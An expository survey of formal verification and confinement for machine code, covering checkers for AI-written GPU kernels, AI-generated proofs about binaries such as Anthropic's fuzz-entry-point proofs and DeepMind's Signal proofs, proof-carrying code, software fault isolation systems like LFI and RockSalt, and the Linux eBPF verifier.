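The four recent kernels without a proof include both BitDelta kernels, so the biggest speedup in the study has been checked only by tests. Costa and colleagues don't say why each kernel lacks a proof, but setting a sign bit directly is a trick of this last kind.

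Volta also needs a trusted PTX version of the original program, because it compares PTX with PTX. In practice, that version comes from the ordinary Triton compiler. Costa and colleagues suggest that AI translation may be most useful for new chips without a good compiler. Such a chip might have no trusted code to compare with the model's code, and somebody would first have to build a checker for the chip's instructions.

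### Racer and Dirigo

Two newer checkers, Racer and Dirigo, support a wider range of programs than the original Volta. Vu and Tan developed Racer, and *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) presents Dirigo. Both checkers run PTX symbolically and treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Their developers used them mainly to look for bugs.

| | Racer | Dirigo |
|---|---|---|
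| What it compares | Two kernels, or two series of kernels | A program with its own CUDA kernels and the PyTorch original |
| How it saves work | Reuses a proof for outputs with the same form | Checks a few output locations first |
| Tested on | 2,408 kernels from open-source libraries | 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed tests |
| Proved equivalent | 1,698, each for at least one configuration | 1,646, at every output location |
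| Bugs found | 82, of which 76 were new | 600 faulty programs |
| Couldn't handle | 499 kernels | 1,872 programs, and 1,175 more timed out |

(CUDA is NVIDIA's version of C++ for GPUs, and PyTorch is a widely used library for neural networks.)

Racer runs all the thread blocks of both kernels, so it can compare kernels that divide the work differently. It also handles many atomic operations by collecting all the updates to a location and combining them at the end, provided that their order can't affect the result. Addition qualifies because Racer uses exact arithmetic, although on a real GPU the order can change the rounding. To decide whether two expressions are equal, Racer first uses a computer algebra program, then tries particular numbers to find a difference, and finally uses Z3.

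Some of the 82 bugs would be very hard to find by testing. A kernel in the attorch library should replace every number from −0.5 to 0.5 with zero, but it leaves exactly 0.5 and −0.5 unchanged. Another kernel computes its 64 results correctly and then writes 4,032 more values past the end of the array, which a test that reads only the 64 results would miss. Vu and Tan judge that even a tester who could try every possible input would catch only 47 of the 82. Volta caught only nine, mostly because the kernels used instructions it didn't support. This comparison favours Racer, since it includes only bugs that Racer had helped to find.

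A proof from Racer covers only one choice of input sizes and thread counts, so the same kernel might fail with an array one element longer. An AI agent also drafted some of the reference kernels under the researchers' direction. If one of those references is wrong, a kernel judged "equivalent" to it can be wrong too.

A bug that shows up for very few inputs often affects nearly every position in the output, so Dirigo picks one output location and uses a solver to check whether the two programs agree there for all inputs. It treats the thread's number as a variable instead of running two million threads separately, and splits the run only where threads take different branches.

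One program in its test set should add 64 numbers but adds only 32. It then applies GELU, which turns any strongly negative number into almost exactly zero. In the tests, both the correct and the incorrect sums were strongly negative, so the results were nearly the same. Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 outputs, and the largest error was 0.0005, while the tests allowed 0.01. A solver can look for an input whose sums are less negative, so that the outputs clearly differ.

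Of the 600 faulty programs, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for instance through data races, and 226 computed the wrong result. In 218 of those 226, the first location that Dirigo tried exposed the error. This supports the idea behind Dirigo, but less strongly than it may seem, because Dirigo is most likely to miss bugs that affect only a few locations. The 600 programs also include many near-copies and cover just 68 tasks.

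A proof has to cover every location in a program, while a search for bugs can stop after a few. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that covering every location would take Dirigo less than an hour each for 58% of the programs in which it found no bug, and seven years for the slowest.

### Letting a model write the proof

Volta, Racer and Dirigo find their proofs by fixed procedures. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to write proofs for 100 CUDA kernels written by Claude Sonnet 4. In the first stage, a model adds notes to a kernel stating which memory each thread may read or write. VerCors, a program verifier, then checks that the threads can't interfere with each other or access memory outside their arrays. This worked for 74 kernels. Most of the failures came from VerCors's solver, which could fail on a correct kernel because of a trivial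 change in wording.

The second stage checks what the kernel computes. Ordinary software translates the PyTorch original into Rocq. A model then writes a Rocq formula for the CUDA kernel and proves that the formula equals the translation. The proof checker confirms this proof but doesn't examine the kernel, so a model also rewrites the formula as an annotation in the CUDA code, and VerCors checks the kernel against that annotation. Fourteen kernels passed every check, all of them simple ones in which each thread computes one output.

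No tool checks that the note matches the formula. Chatterjee and colleagues compared them by hand, and an example in their paper shows why this is necessary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The Rocq proof correctly establishes that (x + |x|)/2 does this. But both the note and the kernel, as printed, compute x + |x|/2, which turns 2 into 3. VerCors would not report an error, because the note and the kernel agree. The missing brackets may be only a misprint, but a model could make the same mistake, and every automatic check would still succeed.

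Browne and colleagues avoid this step by translating CUDA into Lean with ordinary software, which supports only a small part of the language. *LARK* (2026) also uses fixed definitions for the translation. People define the GPU and each of its operations in Lean once for each programming language, and Lean derives the meaning of every new kernel from those definitions. Models then split the kernel into segments and prove each one. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five of the harder kernels in one collection. The system also verified nine of ten kernels picked at random from software that serves language models to users, and found a new data race in the tenth. These proofs also assume exact arithmetic.

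## Can a binary be proved safe without trusting its source or its author?

Volta, Racer and Dirigo each compare a new program with a trusted one. If a model writes a binary from a request in English, there is no trusted program to compare it with, and buyers of commercial software rarely get to see its source. A proof can still start from the bytes and a mathematical description of the processor. Such a proof does not depend on who or what wrote the program, or on the language it was written in.

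### A theorem about twelve bytes

Programs that handle passwords should erase them from memory after use. This x86 routine sets n bytes to zero, starting at address a. The caller puts a in `rdi` and n in `rsi`.

| Address | Machine code | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | `C6 07 00` | `mov byte ptr [rdi], 0` | Writes a zero at the address in `rdi` |
| 03 | `48 FF C7` | `inc rdi` | Moves on to the next address |
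| 06 | `48 FF CE` | `dec rsi` | Lowers the count by one |
| 09 | `75 F5` | `jne` to address 00 | Repeats unless the count is now zero |
| 0B | `C3` | `ret` | Returns to the caller |

A proof about this code needs an instruction-set model, which is a formal semantics of the processor's instructions. The model describes the machine's state as the contents of its registers, flags and memory, and gives each instruction a rule for computing the next state. For `dec rsi` the rule is roughly

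```
rsi  becomes  rsi − 1, modulo 2⁶⁴
ZF   becomes  1 if the new rsi is 0, and 0 otherwise
rip  becomes  rip + 3
```

ZF is the zero flag, which `jne` reads to decide whether to jump. The register `rip` holds the address of the next instruction, and `dec rsi` is three bytes long. If an instruction tries to access memory that the program is not allowed to access, the model gives no next state, and the run is stuck.

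The theorem has two parts. The precondition states what must be true when the routine starts:

- The twelve bytes are in memory, and `rip` points to the first of them.
- `rdi` = a, `rsi` = n, and n is at least 1.
- The program may write to the n bytes from a to a + n − 1. These contain neither the routine itself nor the return address, which is on the stack.

The postcondition is that when the code returns, the n bytes are all zero, the rest of the program's memory is unchanged, and the processor continues at the return address. The theorem is that from every state that satisfies the precondition, the machine reaches a state that satisfies the postcondition without getting stuck.

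As in translation validation, the loop needs an invariant, but here the invariant describes one program instead of relating two. Whenever the processor is at address 00, there is a number k, from 0 to n − 1, such that

`rdi` = a + k, `rsi` = n − k, the first k bytes are zero, and no byte outside the n has changed

At the start k is 0, and the invariant follows from the precondition. Suppose it holds for some k. The `mov` writes to address a + k, which is one of the n permitted bytes because k is less than n, so the machine doesn't get stuck and the first k + 1 bytes are zero. Then `rdi` becomes a + k + 1 and `rsi` becomes n − k − 1. If `rsi` isn't zero, the processor jumps back and the invariant holds for k + 1. If it is zero, then k + 1 = n, so all n bytes are zero. The `ret` goes to the right place because the loop never wrote over the return address. The loop ends because `rsi` falls by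 one on each pass.

Without the condition that n is at least 1, the proof fails at its first step, because no k from 0 to n − 1 exists when n is 0. That failure reveals a real bug. When n is 0, the routine erases one byte it shouldn't, subtracts 1 from `rsi`, which wraps around from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and keeps erasing memory until the operating system stops it. Either the routine needs an extra check or every caller has to ensure that n isn't 0.

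One can also prove a weaker theorem, a safety theorem, whose postcondition requires only that the routine returns and changes nothing outside the n bytes. A version that wrote ones instead of zeros (`C6 07 01`) would satisfy it, and so would a version that wrote nothing and left the password in memory.

### Models of the processor

The proof is only as reliable as the rules that define what `mov`, `inc` and the other instructions do. Computer scientists at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere developed a language called Sail for writing such rules. Software can turn a single Sail description into definitions for several proof assistants and an emulator that runs ordinary programs. Engineers can then test the description that the proofs use by comparing the emulator's results with those of a real chip. The official formal model of RISC-V is written in Sail, and ARM's machine-readable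 description can be translated into Sail automatically.

x86 has no official model of this kind. Intel's manual describes the instructions in thousands of pages of prose and pseudocode, which researchers have to formalise themselves. In 2019 Sandeep Dasgupta and colleagues published a semantics for 3,155 variants of x86 instructions, and found errors in the manual on the way. Basic 64-bit RISC-V has only around 50 instructions, which makes it a popular choice for proofs.

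### Getting beyond single loops

In a large program, it soon becomes unwieldy to state for every function what it leaves unchanged. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, removes most of this work. Write {P} C {Q} for the theorem that code C, started in a state satisfying P, doesn't get stuck and ends in a state satisfying Q. Write P ∗ R when P and R describe separate parts of the state. The logic then has the rule

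from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

Suppose the caller of the erasing routine keeps an encryption key elsewhere in memory. If R is "the key is at address b", the rule implies that the key is still there after the routine runs, without any need to analyze the loop again. A function therefore needs only one proof for all its callers.

Magnus Myreen, Michael Gordon and Konrad Slind found a way to take the registers and flags out of the human's part of the proof. Their method of 2008, decompilation into logic, turns machine code into a mathematical function. For the erasing routine the function would be something like

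```
erase(a, n, m) =
    let m2 = m with byte a set to 0
    if n = 1 then m2
    else erase(a + 1, n − 1, m2)
```

where m stands for the contents of memory. An ordinary decompiler, such as Ghidra, may get this wrong. Myreen's tool also produces a HOL4 proof that the machine code computes the function, together with a condition listing the memory it must be allowed to use. A person can then prove things about `erase` by simple induction. If the ARM and x86 versions of a program decompile to the same function, one such proof covers both. Myreen and Gordon verified interpreters for the language Lisp on ARM, x86 and PowerPC with this method, and it later supplied the machine-code half of the seL4 project's proof.

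The best-known machine-code proofs in everyday use are in s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of arithmetic for cryptography. Its routines are in x86 and ARM assembly, and John Harrison, the creator of HOL Light, leads the proofs. One of them multiplies numbers modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which a common method for agreeing on encryption keys uses. Each number occupies four 64-bit words in memory, and its value is

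x = w₀ + 2⁶⁴w₁ + 2¹²⁸w₂ + 2¹⁹²w₃

Under the theorem, if memory holds x and y when the routine starts, it holds xy mod p when the routine finishes, and only certain registers and memory locations have changed. This is much stronger than safety because it specifies the exact result for all 2⁵¹² pairs of inputs. Tests are a poor substitute, since random testing won't find a forgotten carry between words if that carry occurs for only one pair in 2⁶⁴.

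The proof starts from the bytes in the object file, so nobody has to trust the assembler. This also lets Amazon's engineers use code that is hard to read. For some ARM routines, a program called SLOTHY searches for the fastest order of instructions, and a HOL Light proof then shows that the reordered version computes the same result as the readable one. Amazon reported in 2024 that new proved routines let its Graviton2 processors make 33% to 94% more RSA signatures per second, depending on the length of the key.

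Cryptographic arithmetic suits this method well because the routines are short, their specifications already exist in mathematics, and they run on so many computers that verifying them is worth a specialist's time. Few other programs have all of these advantages.

### Proof-carrying code

SLOTHY and HOL Light both run inside Amazon. Necula, who later built the translation validator for GCC, proposed in 1997 that proofs should travel with programs from strangers. He called this proof-carrying code. It works in four steps:

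1. The consumer, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy. For example, the code may read one block of memory and write to another, and must leave everything else alone.
2. The producer writes the machine code, adds the loop invariants, and finds a proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The consumer's software reads the code once and generates a formula, the verification condition, which is true only if the code is safe.
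4. A small proof checker confirms that the producer's proof is a proof of this formula. If so, the consumer runs the code, at full speed and with no further checks.

The producer does the hard work of constructing a safety proof, and the consumer only has to check it. The proof shows that the program is safe, whereas a digital signature only identifies who sent it. An attacker also can't get unsafe code accepted by changing the program in transit. The old proof usually won't fit the formula for the altered code, and if it does, the altered code is also safe.

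The consumer's software generates the formula to be proved, so the producer can't substitute an easier one. The checker would have rejected the trivial `True` theorems that ended up in the Lean port of CompCert.

Necula and Peter Lee had already tried the idea on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on every incoming network packet to decide which application should receive it. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly for DEC's Alpha processor. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took a few milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than those protected by an interpreter or by checks during execution.

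Proof-carrying code stalled mainly because somebody had to write the proofs. Necula and Lee built a compiler that produced them automatically, but only for basic properties that the source language already guaranteed, such as never using a number as a pointer. For any stronger policy, an expert had to work on the proof for each program. The consumer also had to trust more than the small proof checker. Andrew Appel pointed out in 2001 that in one commercial version, the software that generated the formula to be proved was 23,000 lines of C. He proposed stating the theorem directly about a model of the instruction set, which removes this software from the trusted base but makes the proofs even longer.

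Language models address the shortage of proof writers. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed a human "project manager". Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model, and said he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to human-written code without one.

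zkSecurity, a company that works on the security of cryptographic software, describes an experiment that comes close to Necula's scheme, with a model as the producer. An engineer there has Claude Code write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean, with no C or Rust involved. The programs are meant for zero-knowledge virtual machines, which can convince outsiders that a program ran correctly without showing them its data. If such a program has a bug, the outsiders see little except meaningless-looking numbers, so finding out what went wrong can be impossible. The approach goes back to a 2013 paper, *Coq: The world's best macro assembler?*, which the engineer had read about ten years earlier. The labour of writing the proofs by hand had been the obstacle.

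### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Most existing software has neither a proof nor a specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a way to get specifications for some of it without writing them from scratch. Anthropic's security researchers, working with the formal verification start-up Theorem, took their specifications from OSS-Fuzz. This Google service continuously fuzzes open-source libraries, running them on masses of generated inputs to find crashes.

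For each library, the developers provide one or more entry points, short functions that pass an input to the library. For a library that reads documents, an entry point might look like this:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    document *d = parse(data, size);
    if (d) release(d);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function over and over with different data. Every run that ends normally supports a claim about a single input. The researchers had Claude prove the claim for all of them:

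for every input of less than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally

There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no fuzzer can test them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks.

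Rocq's proof checker confirmed the proofs, which are about RISC-V binaries. They total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary with 18,000 instructions needed some 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes discarded attempts.

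At 33 lines per instruction, the proof of the twelve-byte routine would run to 165 lines instead of one paragraph. Much of a formal proof consists of facts that a human reader takes for granted, such as that a + k is still a valid 64-bit address. Nobody needs to read these lines, but anyone who wants to rely on the theorem without trusting Anthropic has to run Rocq on all of them. This takes far longer than the few milliseconds needed to check the proofs for Necula and Lee's packet filters.

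A proof may fail because the code has a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, some of them in code that had been tested for years. One is a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. An attempted proof must cover every case, including inputs that a fuzzer is very unlikely to generate. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of the Monad blockchain also exposed bugs that leading models had missed when they searched the code directly.

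Claude changed some of the libraries before proving them safe, so those proofs don't apply to the versions people had already installed. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of programs that Claude couldn't prove safe.

### What the 239 theorems cover

Each theorem covers only the functions that its entry point calls, and only for the ways it uses them. A library may have many other functions. The model has a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. Real programs often run several threads, and a program that works with one thread can crash when two threads change the same data. OpenNET lists such problems among the remaining risks, along with dynamic linking and faulty hardware.

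Dynamic linking matters because it leaves some of the code a program uses outside the binary. Anthropic's researchers linked each library statically, so the binary contains all the code it uses, including musl, a small version of the standard C library. They acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the GNU project's much larger C library. The operating system then loads glibc as a separate file when the program starts, and an update can replace that file at any time.

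So people mostly run different binaries from the ones Claude proved safe. The proofs are still good evidence about those other binaries, because a missing bounds check in the source would normally have shown up in the RISC-V version too. But if the source has undefined behaviour, the x86 compiler may delete a safety check that the RISC-V compiler keeps. To get the same guarantee for the x86 binary, someone has to do the proof again for that binary.

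The theorems also do little to establish that a library gives the right answer. In the example above, a `parse` function that ignored its input and always reported failure would pass. Entry points with assertions can establish more. For instance, a fuzz test for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and assert that it equals the original. A proof then shows that no input under 64 MB is corrupted, but the theorem would also hold for a compressor that returned its input unchanged.

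In two further experiments, Claude worked from specifications that do describe the right answer. It proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the format's official definition, RFC 1950. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, in Rust, and proved that the interpreter follows a formal semantics of Python. This second proof used Verus, which verifies Rust source code, so it doesn't extend to the binary. The researchers then compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard implementation, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them. According to OpenNET, the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases. The proof doesn't rule out such disagreements, because it only shows that the interpreter follows the formal semantics, and CPython doesn't always do so.

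People wrote these libraries and ordinary compilers translated them, but the theorems don't depend on that. The same theorems could be stated about a binary written by an AI model, though a proof might be harder to find if the code followed none of a compiler's usual patterns.

### A process on x86, from start to exit

A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about the kind of binary that Anthropic had left out. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes it as the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of an x86 Linux program that includes glibc. The project began in mid-September, and language models did much of the work under expert guidance.

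Zellic and V12 chose binaries for the same reasons as Anthropic. A proof about machine code doesn't require trusting a compiler, and the same processor model works for every programming language. Leip also expects a processor model to be simpler than a model of a full source language, and mentions hand-optimised machine code, which has no source code to verify.

A C programmer thinks of a program as starting at its `main` function, but the processor has executed a great deal of code by then. The proof follows a process through all of it:

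1. Linux starts the process with the system call `execve`.
2. glibc sets itself up. Among other things, it examines the processor and picks the fastest version of each of several routines.
3. `main` runs, reserves memory, reads input and writes output.
4. The process ends with the system call `exit_group`.

According to the theorem, every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may also crash or get stuck while glibc initializes, but the theorem limits what it can do before then, such as what it can print. A program that always crashed during initialization would therefore satisfy the theorem. This is a reasonable choice for security, since a program that stops before it reads any input does little harm, but anyone who depends on the program has to run it to check that it starts.

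glibc makes even tiny programs complicated. On x86, a plain C program with glibc executes about ten times as many different instructions before `main` as a RISC-V program with musl does. One of the routines it calls is `strcmp`, which compares two strings:

| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on the x86 processor in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Return instructions | 1 | 12 |

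The short version compares one character at a time. The long one uses AVX-512, a set of x86 instructions that process dozens of bytes at once, so it often reads past the end of a string, which C does not allow. In machine code this is safe if the extra bytes are in the same page, the 4,096-byte unit in which x86 processors normally protect memory. When a string ends near a page boundary, the routine must switch to a more careful method, and the proof must show that it always does so in time.

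The choice of routines also explains the theorem's oddest assumption, which is that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine. On a different processor, glibc might choose another version of `strcmp`, with different instructions that the proof never examined. The theorem further assumes that

- Linux never refuses a request for more memory,
- nothing outside the process interferes with it,
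- the user hasn't changed glibc's settings, and
- a small piece of code that Linux adds to every process, the vDSO, is either absent or identical to the one on the test machine.

The model, like Anthropic's, covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs. The program must also load at a fixed address, whereas Linux distributions now usually build programs that can load at a random address to make attacks harder. Leip calls the release a research preview. It shows that verifying x86 code and glibc is feasible, although Anthropic's 239 entry points cover far more code. Much of the work can be reused, because every statically linked program with the same version of glibc needs the same start-up code and processor model.

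### Beyond "it doesn't crash"

A program can satisfy every safety theorem described above without doing its job. For example, a messaging app's encryption function could return each message unchanged, yet never crash or access memory it shouldn't. In November 2026, Google DeepMind addressed the harder question of whether code does what it is supposed to do. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs about `libsignal`, the library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. Like the s2n-bignum proofs, these describe what the code is supposed to achieve, but they cover a complete protocol instead of a single calculation.

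The proofs concern the library's unmodified ARM machine code and cover two parts of the protocol. In the handshake, two phones agree on their first shared secret, by a method that should withstand quantum computers. In the ratchet, they keep replacing their keys as the conversation continues. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove four properties:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | An eavesdropper can't learn the first shared secret |
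| Authentication | Each phone is really talking to the other, not to an impostor |
| Forward secrecy | Someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages |
| Post-compromise security | After a theft of keys, later messages become secret again |

An agent first writes the specifications in Lean under human guidance. A team of other agents then searches for the proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the specification that people have approved, so the agents can't change the theorem. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, the announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), reports only "over three million". The specifications and the model of the ARM processor total about 26,000 lines.

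VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) notes that these theorems cover conversations between two people but not group chats, and the library but not the Android and iPhone apps around it. They don't cover key generation either. If a phone picked its secret keys predictably, an attacker could guess them even if the rest of the code was correct. The theorems also exclude side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, even though these would be easiest to see in machine code. The proofs revealed no new flaws in the parts they covered, which fits Signal's reputation as carefully written software.

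A safety theorem like Anthropic's can reuse a fuzz test that already exists. For a theorem like forward secrecy, someone has to define what an attacker can do, which keys count as stolen and when. The 26,000 trusted lines contain those definitions, and a mistake in them could make the theorem true but worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that getting such definitions right is the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to construct.

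## Can unknown machine code be confined instead of proved correct?

Most programs need their own specification, but one useful specification applies to all of them. It forbids code from reading or writing memory outside its own region, or calling any function its host has not provided. A photo viewer could then use an image decoder of unknown origin without letting it read the user's passwords, though the decoder might still garble a picture.

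Operating systems already confine programs by running them as separate processes, with hardware protecting each one's memory, but switching between processes is slow. *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) reports that a switch takes 15,770 processor cycles on a Pixel 7 phone, compared with 2 for an ordinary function call. Software fault isolation, which Robert Wahbe and colleagues introduced in the early 1990s, confines code inside the host's own process by restricting the instructions it may contain. In LFI, a call into confined code takes 74 cycles.

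By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it stays inside its memory region. Software fault isolation avoids this problem by accepting only programs written in a style that makes this easy to check. It rejects all others, including many harmless programs.

### A masked store

*Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) introduced a recent system of this kind, called LFI, for 64-bit ARM processors. LFI gives the confined code a 4 GiB region, called a sandbox, whose starting address ends in eight zeros in hexadecimal. It also reserves some registers, including `x21`, which always holds the starting address, and `x18`, which always holds an address inside the sandbox.

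Suppose the sandbox starts at 5 0000 0000, and the code contains the instruction `str x0, [x1]`, which stores the eight bytes of `x0` at the address in `x1`. LFI's verifier rejects this, because `x1` could hold any address. It accepts the following pair instead:

```
add x18, x21, w1, uxtw
str x0, [x18]
```

`w1` is the lower half of `x1` (its last eight hexadecimal digits). The first instruction adds `w1` to the sandbox's starting address and ignores the rest of `x1`.

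| Address in `x1` | Address in `x18` | Effect of the store |
|---|---|---|
| 5 0000 1000 | 5 0000 1000 | The same as without the mask |
| 7 1234 5678 | 5 1234 5678 | Lands inside the sandbox instead of outside |
| 5 FFFF FFFF | 5 FFFF FFFF | Starts at the sandbox's last byte and runs past its end |

LFI handles the last case by leaving a range of addresses on each side of the sandbox with no memory behind them, so the processor stops the program when it tries to write there.

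The code might also jump straight to the second instruction and skip the mask. This is harmless because the verifier allows only masking instructions to change `x18`, so `x18` still holds an address inside the sandbox. For simple loads and stores, ARM can do the masking within the load or store instruction itself, which adds no overhead.

Jumps to a computed address go through a masked register too. The verifier forbids system calls, which programs normally use to open files or send data through the operating system. Confined code has to call LFI's runtime instead, through a table of addresses that the code can read but not change. The runtime can refuse a request, such as one to open a file in a certain folder.

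The verifier reads the binary once from start to end and checks each instruction against these rules. In 2024, its core had 300 lines of Rust, not counting a disassembler it relied on, and processed 34 megabytes per second. Yedidia and Garfinkel report that the 2025 version has about 400 lines and processes more than 500 megabytes per second. The compiler does not have to be trusted, because the verifier checks the finished machine code.

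### Jumps into the middle of an instruction

ARM instructions are all four bytes long, and the processor can only start one at an address that is a multiple of four. x86 has no such rule, so a jump into the middle of a harmless instruction can reach a forbidden one. For example, `B8 CD 80 00 00` only loads a number, but its second and third bytes, `CD 80`, encode an instruction that makes a Linux system call.

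Google's Native Client, which let websites run machine code in the Chrome browser, solved this by dividing the code into 32-byte blocks. Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, in *RockSalt*, give its rules for 32-bit x86:

1. Read from the first byte, the code consists entirely of permitted instructions.
2. An instruction starts at every 32nd byte.
3. Just before a jump to an address in a register, the code sets the last five bits of that address to zero, which rounds it down to a multiple of 32.
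4. This masking instruction and the jump are in the same block.
5. A jump with a fixed destination must go to the start of an instruction that the verifier has read, and that instruction can't itself be a jump through a register.

For example, a computed jump to address 4073 (in hexadecimal) goes to 4060 instead. Computed jumps can therefore land only at the start of a block, where the verifier has already found an instruction. Rules 4 and 5 stop the code from jumping past the mask. The compiler has to fill the gaps in the blocks with instructions that do nothing. According to Yedidia, this padding and the masks made 64-bit x86 binaries 62% larger on average. LFI uses blocks on x86 but not on ARM, where binaries grew by 8%.

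### Proving the verifier

If the verifier has a bug, confined code may be able to escape. Google held a contest to find such bugs in Native Client, and attackers could have exploited some of the bugs in early versions. Google's verifier was about 600 statements of C that mixed decoding instructions with enforcing the rules.

RockSalt, from 2012, is a proved replacement for Google's checker. Morrisett and colleagues wrote it in about 80 lines of Rocq, plus tables that a proved program generates from a description of x86 instructions. They proved that any program RockSalt accepts stays within its sandbox. They translated the 80 lines by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C, which they tested but didn't prove. The C version checked a large generated program in 0.24 seconds, while Google's checker took 0.90. RockSalt did not support floating-point instructions.

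LFI's rules allow a more automatic proof because a permitted ARM instruction is safe wherever it appears. In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) wrote an invariant of about 20 lines, including the conditions that `x21` holds the start of the sandbox, `x18` is in or very near the sandbox, and the next instruction is inside it. They then ran the verifier on all 2³² possible four-byte instructions and used an SMT solver to check that each accepted instruction preserves the invariant and can't reach memory outside the sandbox. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine.

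Confinement is so much easier to establish than correctness mainly because a single invariant covers every program the verifier accepts. That invariant holds at the start, and each permitted instruction preserves it. By contrast, the routine that erased a password needed an invariant for its particular loop.

The final check found no bugs in the verifier. Earlier versions had bugs because they permitted some instructions that changed registers in ways the developers had not expected. The proof doesn't cover the runtime or the x86 version, which permits too many instruction sequences to try one by one.

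### WebAssembly

WebAssembly has since replaced Native Client in browsers. It is a portable format that a compiler on the user's machine translates into machine code, adding the safety checks. Most systems simply trust this compiler. But compilers also optimise the code after adding the checks. In one compiler, Lucet, an optimisation that moved calculations out of loops let malicious code read memory outside its sandbox.

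In 2021, Johnson, Thien and colleagues presented VeriWasm, a verifier for Lucet's output, in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"). Since the compiler may have moved a check far from the access it protects, VeriWasm has to follow values through each function, for instance by tracking which registers are certain to hold a number below 2³². It accepted all 119 modules tested, in a median time of 1.7 seconds, and caught all 11 bugs in a collection from earlier systems.

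VeriWasm's developers also proved its analysis sound in Rocq and found several missing checks while doing so. For example, an early version assumed that a function always restores certain registers before it returns. The disassembler and the runtime remain unproved, and VeriWasm works only with Lucet.

| System | Size of the checker | Average slowdown of the confined code |
|---|---|---|
| Native Client | About 600 statements of C | 5% to 7% |
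| RockSalt | Under 100 lines of C, plus tables | As for Native Client |
| VeriWasm | About 3,000 lines of Rust | None beyond WebAssembly's own |
| LFI | 300 to 400 lines | 6% to 7% |

WebAssembly slowed programs by 18% to 67% in Yedidia's tests of three standard engines, which did not include Lucet. If LFI masks only stores and jumps, its slowdown on ARM falls to between 1% and 2%, but the confined code can then read all of the host's memory.

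### The eBPF verifier

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel to filter network traffic or monitor the machine. They arrive as instructions for a simple virtual processor, which the kernel usually translates into machine code. Before translation, the kernel's verifier tries to prove that each program ends and that every memory access is within bounds. This is harder than masking addresses, because the verifier has to work out what values each register can hold on every path.

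*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that its verifier rejects. The program writes n bytes to an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − n more bytes after them, so it can't go past the end. The verifier calculates that n and 800 − n are each between 0 and 800, but it doesn't record that the two are related. It therefore rejects the program because, under those limits alone, the second write could reach byte 800 + 800 = 1,600.

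Programmers spend time rewriting safe programs that the eBPF verifier rejects. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 such rewrites in popular eBPF projects. In 27 of them, developers had to split a large program into smaller ones. The paper proposes Rex, which relies on the Rust language and run-time checks instead of the verifier.

The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. It had grown to more than 22,000 lines by Linux 6.11, and a mistake in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. In one bug from 2023, it failed to check a branch of the program, which let attackers read and write any kernel memory. In July 2025, one researcher reported 11 vulnerabilities in the eBPF subsystem at once, according to *Linux kernel* (Solar Designer, 2025).

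Researchers have proved parts of the verifier correct. One group automatically checked the verifier's range calculations in 16 kernel versions, found bugs in older ones, and proved the calculations sound in Linux 5.19. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) covers one routine, which multiplies numbers when only some of their bits are known. Linux 6.18 adopted the improved routine. *AI-Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (Khalili and Cauli, 2026) describes work at Huawei on a separate verifier for the networking toolkit DPDK.

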